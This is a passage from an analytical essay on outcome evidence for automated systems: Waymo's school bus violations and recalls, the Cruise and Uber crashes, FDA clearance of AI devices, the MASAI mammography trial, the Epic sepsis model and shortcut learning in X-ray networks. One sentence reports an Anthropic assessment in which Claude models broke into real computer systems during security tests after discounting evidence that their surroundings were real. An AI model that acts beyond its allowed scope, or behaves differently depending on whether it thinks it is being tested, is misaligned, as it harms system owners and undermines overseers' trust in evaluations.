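Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations it had counted came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that new software was in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing the software and those cars may not have received it. Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that two or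 three more violations followed the tests. By mid-January the district had counted 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate vehicles, has looked closely at one of these. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened on 12 January:

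- An empty Waymo was travelling towards a school bus that was picking up students, and it was the first vehicle to stop.
- Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.
- The Waymo drove past the bus.

Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and no crash occurred.

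In this case the software stopped the car and sent the relevant question to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly. This violation could have happened even if Waymo had fully repaired the August fault. The two failures would look identical in a list of violations, but they need different remedies. The August fault needs a change to the software's priorities, while this one needs better-trained remote staff, a clearer view of the bus, or a rule that a remote assistant can't overrule a stop arm.

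In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy had worked. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's original explanation therefore did not account for all the failures.

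The software fix may have reduced Waymo's school bus incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The affected software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. Almost a year has passed since then, and the fleet now drives about twice as many miles a week. If, to use invented figures, 20 incidents happened in the two months before the fix and 30 in the year after, most would have come after it, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has the real totals and is keeping them confidential.

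Austin's figures suggest a real improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in the three months to mid-November and five in the next two months. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it had issued 25 tickets in total by early March 2026, which implies only about one more in eight weeks. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation usually leads to a citation only where a bus has a camera or police are present, so some violations may have gone uncited. But Austin's cameras were also in place in the autumn, when they produced far more tickets.

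### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In a one-day survey described in School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026), 101,334 American bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes, or about one for every two drivers. The organisers project 38.4 million over a whole school year, including those affecting bus drivers who didn't take part.

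Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 passes a year, which is about 195 in each week of a 36-week school year. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars committed about 1.5 a week, or roughly 1 in every 130. Whether that is a lot depends on how much of the traffic was Waymo's, which can only be a rough estimate:

- **Waymo's driving.** The whole fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, and Austin accounts for about 8% of its driverless miles to date. That suggests about 160,000 miles a week in Austin.
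- **Everyone's driving.** Americans drive roughly 9,600 miles per person a year, which comes to about 185 million miles a week for a city of a million people.

On these figures, Waymo drove about 1 in every 1,150 miles but committed 1 in every 130 violations, so its cars passed stopped buses about nine times as often per mile as human drivers did. The true ratio is probably lower, because much human driving is on freeways, where school buses don't stop, while robotaxis spend more time on busy city streets. But correcting for these differences would have to cut the ratio ninefold to make the cars as good as human drivers that autumn, which seems unlikely. By early 2026, when Waymo received about one ticket in eight weeks, the same crude method puts its cars roughly level with human drivers, although a single ticket is very weak evidence. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers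 pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company hasn't said how its cars compared.

So a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers was, for a few months, probably worse than they are at stopping for school buses. Both can be true because illegal passes hardly ever injure anyone. GHSA's *School Bus Safety Action Plan* (2026) counts 1,279 children killed within 10 feet of a school bus over 55 years because of driver error, or about 23 a year. Even if illegal passes caused all of those deaths, there would be about one death per 1.7 million passes at the current rate of illegal passing, so an approver who only adds up expected deaths would barely notice Waymo's fault.

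The absence of collisions is therefore almost no evidence that Waymo's cars passed the buses safely, because careless human drivers would almost certainly have the same record after so few passes. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is probably below 12% per pass. Waymo's better argument is that the cars were still using their sensors to detect and avoid children as they drove past. That should make each pass less dangerous than one by a driver who never noticed the bus. But it doesn't address the problem that children rely on traffic to wait for the bus, just as they do at a guarded crossing.

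### Tempe, Cruise and the San Francisco power cut

A system can also fail to make a distinction because its designers left it out. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

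In this case the output depended on whether there was a crosswalk, which is irrelevant to whether a car should brake for a person in the road. A test with a pedestrian in the middle of a block could have exposed the problem. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The missing distinction was one part of the explanation, and an attentive safety driver could have prevented the death.

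Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes an October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a collision, which is normally the right thing to do. But the sensors did not detect that the woman was underneath, so the car dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb.

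In a crash rate, this would count as one injury crash whether or not the car dragged her. The investigation was much more informative, but it depended on Cruise telling the truth, and the company left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. Cruise later admitted responsibility and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors eventually closed the business. Investigators of the school bus case have a milder version of this problem, because the account of how the software went wrong comes from Waymo.

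Waymo's cars, by contrast, mostly made the right distinction during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Slotkin writes that the cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, as Waymo had intended, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before going ahead. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections with their hazard lights on, and human drivers had to steer around them. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash.

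Slotkin sees this as a case of cars that were safe but looked unsafe. He is right about injuries, and stopping when in doubt is usually better than guessing. But a stopped car can block someone who can't wait. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay had no significant effect on patient care or the overall response. The same obstruction could matter much more if many cars stopped at once.

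The mathematics of track records assumes that failures are independent, and the power cut also showed how that assumption can fail. Knowing how often one car needs help on a normal day isn't enough when every car needs help at once. Neither a long record of ordinary driving nor a test of a single car at a dark intersection would have shown that the remote staff would fall behind.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

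### Fixable errors or a hidden gap

Supporters of outcome evidence can read the school bus case as an error that Waymo could correct in every car at once. The company updated the fleet in 12 days, and Waymo's violations in Austin later fell to almost none. Austin ISD put cameras on its buses in 2024 and began fining drivers, which reduced illegal passes from 10,000–12,000 a year to about 7,000, but each new driver still has to learn separately.

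Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, drew the opposite conclusion. He told The Texas Tribune that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This treats the fleet as a single driver with 25 tickets, which is partly unfair because no human driver covers 160,000 miles a week in Austin. But the comparison is also partly fair, because the cars all run the same software and Waymo can change it. Waymo received its first related citation on 25 September and did not start installing a fix until 5 November.

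Waymo could have acted sooner without understanding the cause. Austin ISD asked it to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students, which would have temporarily narrowed its operating domain. Waymo refused. When it announced the recall, it said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Violations in Austin continued into January.

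Two other recalls, which Waymo filed in November 2026 for 4,488 vehicles each, add to the school bus recall's evidence of a hidden gap. In one, the cars failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed this recall after a collision in which one of its cars followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment knows that the instruction to stop still applies.

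As in the school bus fault, the car obeyed a signal to stop and then moved off before anyone had released it. This may be because the software reacts to each signal as it appears without treating it as an instruction that lasts until somebody ends it. If so, the cars should make similar mistakes elsewhere, for example when a lorry passes between the car and a road worker holding a stop sign. But the incidents may have nothing in common beyond the result, because their known causes are different: a rule about blocking buses, a remote assistant's wrong answer, and an officer the car could no longer see.

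The other November recall concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, which an earlier remedy had not permanently stopped. Slotkin notes that Waymo recalled its software and suspended highway driving in June 2026 after several cars entered sections closed for construction. The cars returned to freeways, and Rivers reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide. At the end of November, the company still had no permanent fix.

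Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that such problems are to be expected because driving is social as well as rule-governed. People wave each other through junctions, and police improvise. He thinks Waymo will have to encounter and solve these situations one at a time, "recall by recall". This prediction is reasonable if each remedy works and the remaining situations are rarer than the ones before. Littlewood and Strigini's work on software faults gives some reason to expect the remaining situations to be rarer, but the school bus and freeway recalls are evidence against assuming that each remedy works.

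The harm done so far favors the outcome reading. Neither the school bus violations nor the closed-lane incidents have led to a reported injury, and even a much higher number of violations would be small compared with the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoid. But Slotkin's earlier claim that a software update can correct a whole fleet was too optimistic about how soon a company can know the correction has worked. Waymo declared the school bus problem fixed in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA was still trying to find out why it had continued.

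NHTSA can't tell how large the remaining gap is from the number of citations alone. It would need to know how many times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after 17 November 2025, and how many of those times they failed to wait. It would also need the cause of each failure, to tell whether the same fault kept recurring or new ones were appearing.

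## Medical devices: trials, clearance and performance in new hospitals

Hospitals keep records of the patients an AI system assessed and can find out later who was ill, so they can often get the figures that NHTSA lacks for stopped school buses. They can also randomly assign patients to care with or without the system. Medicine should therefore have the best outcome evidence of any field that uses AI, but it does for only a few systems. American regulators rarely require a trial before a company sells an AI device.

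### What US clearance requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. Most companies use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. They don't have to test it prospectively on patients. A company whose device has no predicate can make a De Novo request, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for higher-risk devices. Of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025).

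Equivalence doesn't clearly count as either kind of evidence. It means that a new device resembles an older one, called its predicate, but nobody may have measured what the predicate did for patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass down a chain of predicates. A device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. In the FDA's defence, most of these devices help radiologists with images they also examine themselves, and a full trial of every measuring tool would probably cost more than the tools' risks justify.

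Learned systems also change after clearance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a company can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application. This saves time, but the tests are written before anyone has seen the update. Such tests could easily have missed how Waymo's August 2025 release changed its cars' behavior at school buses.

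Researchers have counted the devices that rest on prospective studies, in which investigators plan the test first and then collect the data. The counts range from about 2% to 6%:

- Windecker and colleagues found 41 devices with prospective non-randomised studies and 12 with randomised ones, out of 903. The true number may be higher, because more than half of the clinical studies that companies reported didn't state their design.
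- Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found prospective testing for 33 of 717 radiology devices.
- Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, four of which turned out to be retrospective. Only three of the 34 trials had a primary outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

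The last count relied mainly on trial registrations that companies had linked to their FDA summaries, so it could miss trials that university researchers ran after clearance. It is better evidence of what the FDA asks for than of everything researchers know.

The studies are also small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, and the median sample was 300 among those with an available figure. If a condition affects 1% of patients, a sample of 300 would include about three people with it, which is too few to show how well a device detects it.

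### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden produced some of the strongest outcome evidence for any medical AI system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

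Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added two years of follow-up:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
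| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists working with the AI system found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, while false alarms barely changed.

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. They matter because a programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they ruled out an increase of 20% or more. It passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase.

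ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news item supplied by *The Lancet*, describes this as a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses. That is too strong, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases. At these rates, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. England began a trial in November 2026 that should involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

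Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards, so the group had 65 more in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers. Chance could explain some of the excess. Radiologists may also have caught some cancers early, as screening is meant to do, that would otherwise have appeared only after the two years of follow-up. Or some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

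The trial's sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the first figure to 76.9%. That assumption is extreme, because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the ones least likely to become dangerous, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were harmless, because women whose cancers were found early should have fewer cancers later.

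The result on workload is much firmer. The trial is good evidence that a similar programme can drop the second reader for most mammograms without missing many more cancers. It also tested radiologists and software together, as Buijsman recommends. The investigators didn't need to know which features of an image Transpara uses, so the trial supports London's argument about as well as any example from medicine.

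### How the result could fail elsewhere

The MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the investigators did not record the women's ethnicity. A hospital in another country, or with different software, machines, radiologists or patients, has to decide whether the result still applies.

**New scanners and software.** A different machine can change an image's contrast or noise, which can change the score. A cancer that would have scored 10 might then score 9, and the woman would lose her second reader. The change might go unnoticed until her cancer appeared months or years later. Software updates can change scores too. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* retrospectively compared it with version 2.1 and found that the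 share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one, so the update didn't help with these. The newer version is probably at least as good, but MASAI didn't test it.

**Different patients.** Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is encouraging for programmes whose patients differ in either. They couldn't check whether it was consistent across ethnic groups. Windecker and colleagues found that only 29% of clinical studies of FDA-cleared devices reported results by sex, and 23% by age.

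About 30% of the women recalled in MASAI's AI group had cancer. That figure would fall to about 18% in a programme screening women half as likely to have cancer, even if its radiologists and software detected the same share of cancers and wrongly recalled the same share of healthy women. The number of false alarms for each cancer found would double, from 2.3 to 4.6. A hospital that knows its own disease rate can calculate this effect in advance.

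In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group did about 1.15 readings per woman, so at an American clinic that copied the method, they would do about 15% more reading, not the 44% less found in MASAI. The clinic might still find more cancers, but MASAI didn't compare AI support with a single reader.

Using an AI system can also change doctors' habits. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. Doctors who get used to AI help may become worse at working without it, but the study wasn't randomised, so the patients may also have differed. The radiologists in the MASAI trial had learned to read mammograms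 without AI, and a trial of radiologists who learned with it could turn out differently.

### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital can look for such problems through external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or periods not used to build it. The best-known failure is a model that used patients' records to warn staff of sepsis. It came from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

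Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays there and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18% of all patients, figures that Abulibdeh and colleagues still cite as a warning. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

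The two sets of figures are not fully comparable because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In a later Michigan study, Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model looked accurate when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did little better than chance on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors who order that test often already suspect an infection. The model apparently relied partly on signs of that suspicion, which makes it less useful for warning those doctors. It would also perform differently in a hospital where doctors order tests later or less often.

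STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures don't describe the newer version. Local training is a sensible response to differences between hospitals, but it makes a shared track record less useful, because each hospital may be running a different model.

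Supporters of outcome evidence can reasonably cite this case, since researchers discovered the failure by measuring results. Hospitals had relied on outcome figures, but those figures came from elsewhere. Yet validating the model locally would not have been enough if the hospital had counted predictions from the whole stay. Somebody had to ask what the model was responding to before designing the right test.

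### When a doctor must be able to check the reasons

Epic released its sepsis model without FDA clearance. In 2016, Congress had excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and the agency gives its current interpretation in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
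2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that a company describe in plain language the software's inputs, how it developed and validated the method, and the results of clinical studies. The doctor should also see relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The agency adds that it helps to know how the software applied its logic to that patient.

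Whether the FDA regulates software as a device also depends on how urgent the decision is. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be excluded from regulation, but software that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA reasons that a doctor with an urgent decision to make is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A sepsis warning seems clearly urgent, so a company would struggle to use this exclusion for one today. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA took much the same approach in 2022 and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

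The fourth criterion requires more than good results, but software has to meet it only to avoid FDA review. Transpara analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and needs clearance however well its maker explains it. To get 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show equivalence but does not have to let radiologists follow the reasoning behind a score. The American system therefore treats a doctor's ability to check the reasoning as a substitute for the regulator's own check.

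That is a reasonable division of labour if doctors actually do the checking. A doctor who could see that a model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would probably question it. But the legal test is what the software is intended to enable. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment became less careful as their system became more accurate. The FDA acknowledges this tendency, known as automation bias, and says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations. Evidence that users do review them in practice would be more convincing than a well-written description of the method.

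### What recalls reveal

Recalls offer some evidence on whether lighter testing leads to more faults. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% for those without one.

The contrast shrinks when we account for other differences. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware has more ways to break. In Ren and colleagues' model, one typical kind of device has a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year with a clinical study and a 4.9% chance without one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of roughly 1–13% and 2–17%.

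*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger association. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. The analysis did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance. The two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but companies that test their devices clinically may also be more careful in other ways.

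The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned their use, including people not using the software as the manufacturer expected. This points to a gap in testing, as Sivakumar and colleagues found that only 56 of 717 radiology devices had been tested with a person in the loop.

A low recall rate is weak evidence that the remaining devices work well. A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, and a gradual loss of accuracy is hard to notice. If a new scanner causes a hospital's software to miss 25% of cancers instead of 20%, each missed cancer looks like the kind that radiologists have always missed. The hospital would have to track its interval cancers over several years to see the difference.

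### Utah's staged approval

Utah is trying another approach, giving a system more independence as its record grows. In October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

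The narrow range of treatments probably protects patients more than the staging does, because few mistakes with these treatments would cause serious harm. By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. Those limits are acceptable for a mild rash but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

A weekly sample detects common errors well but rare ones poorly. If the system makes a particular mistake with 1 patient in 2,000, there is a 78% chance that the mistake never appears among the first 500 patients. Suppose the system then treats 400 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them (both figures are invented). The mistake will happen about once every five weeks but appear in the sample only about once every 100 weeks, by which time the pilot would probably have ended.

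Checking more prescriptions would not catch errors that leave no trace in the file. Doctors generally avoid some acne treatments, such as topical retinoids, during pregnancy. If the system never asks about pregnancy, or a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, a physician who reviews the same answers and photographs may also approve the prescription. Another skin condition could also look like acne in a photograph to both the system and the physician. The physician's agreement is evidence that a decision looked right. To learn about outcomes, someone would have to contact patients a few weeks later and ask whether their skin had improved and whether they had side effects.

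Whether the physician catches other errors depends on how they draw the sample. A sample of only prescriptions leaves out patients whom the system wrongly turned away, including some with severe acne who needed stronger treatment from a doctor. A random sample will contain few unusual patients, so the physician would learn more by adding patients with other illnesses or contradictory answers. Reviewers may also become less attentive after hundreds of correct prescriptions.

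The risk will rise if Utah extends the same method to other drugs, since a mistaken refill of a heart drug could do much more damage than the wrong acne cream. The state already has a separate pilot for prescription refills, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It could test for known dangers of this sort without waiting for a real patient to appear in a sample. For example, it could submit pairs of invented patients who differ only in one important answer, such as whether they are pregnant, and see whether the prescription changes.

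## Controlled tests of whether a system draws the right distinctions

A tester can run a small controlled experiment on a prescribing system by giving it two invented patients who differ only in whether they are pregnant. If the system normally gives the same answer when asked twice, any change in the prescription must come from the pregnancy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this kind of test a contrastive evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The tester makes edited copies of each input and compares the outputs for the original and its copies.

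Some pairs of test cases should differ in the deciding feature and others only in irrelevant ones, because either kind is easy to pass alone. A system that prescribes the same cream to everyone never changes its prescription because of an irrelevant detail, and one that picks creams at random will often prescribe a different cream when the patient is pregnant.

Matched pairs don't show how often a situation will arise, so they can't replace a record of injuries or missed cancers.

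### Swapping one marker on an X-ray

During the pandemic, many researchers trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. An X-ray usually carries a small marker that shows which side of the body is which. The marker contains no information about the lungs, but its style varies between hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested one such network by swapping the markers on an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, then running the network again.

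They measured the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the network's estimate of the chance that the patient has COVID-19:

- **Patient with COVID-19:** the log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.
- **Patient without COVID-19:** the log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. If the network had put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the new marker alone would raise it to 99%.

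Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's score, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first patient's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the second patient's score by more.

The other kind of pair is much harder to make for X-rays, because the tester would need images of the same patient in the same position with and without the disease. DeGrave and colleagues came close by training another network to make healthy patients' X-rays look like those of COVID-19 patients. That network changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. Networks can evidently learn both real signs of COVID-19 and the shortcuts from these data.

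### High scores that depended on the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a similar problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's area under the curve, the measure Epic used for its sepsis model, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

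About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two places, so the pneumonia network could have used the difference in pneumonia rates. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

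They then ran a controlled experiment on the training data. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at those hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
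| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it trained on, with no sign of a benefit in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The original network, trained on both hospitals, did better in Indiana than networks trained on either one alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. An approver who trusted the 0.931 score might still have picked the best of the three networks, but would have expected it to perform much better in Indiana than it did.

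The COVID-19 networks could use an even stronger shortcut. Researchers commonly took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first set, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from a single region.

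Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers audited hundreds of networks and found that changing a network's design made little difference, while changing the data made a lot. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

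Testing in other hospitals, which is a form of outcome evidence, exposed these failures, but some shortcuts work in other hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals as well as familiar ones, so a good score in an outside hospital could still depend partly on such features.

A shortcut that works in every hospital can still be harmful, as in an example from Zech and colleagues. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that relied on the tube could score well in every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

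### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

In Caruana's pneumonia case, a team in the 1990s trained several models on the same hospital records, and a neural network was the most accurate. The researchers found a problem by reading another model, which produced written rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. They decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

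The 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues used a model that is almost as easy to read as a list of rules. Leaving out some terms for pairs of features, it has the form

log odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each term is a graph or a number that a doctor can inspect and correct. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" shifts the log odds by the same amount for every patient, so reading the asthma term, f₂, gives the same information as running the matched-pair test on every possible patient.

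A tester could have found the asthma rule in the neural network too, by adding asthma to each patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. But the tester would have had to think of asthma first, whereas a doctor reading the additive model sees every feature. Either way, someone needs enough medical knowledge to realise that the rule is dangerous.

### Models that scored the same and behaved differently

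The hospital records pushed every accurate model towards the asthma rule. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem, which they call underspecification. The training data allow several equally accurate models, and arbitrary details of training determine which one a developer gets.

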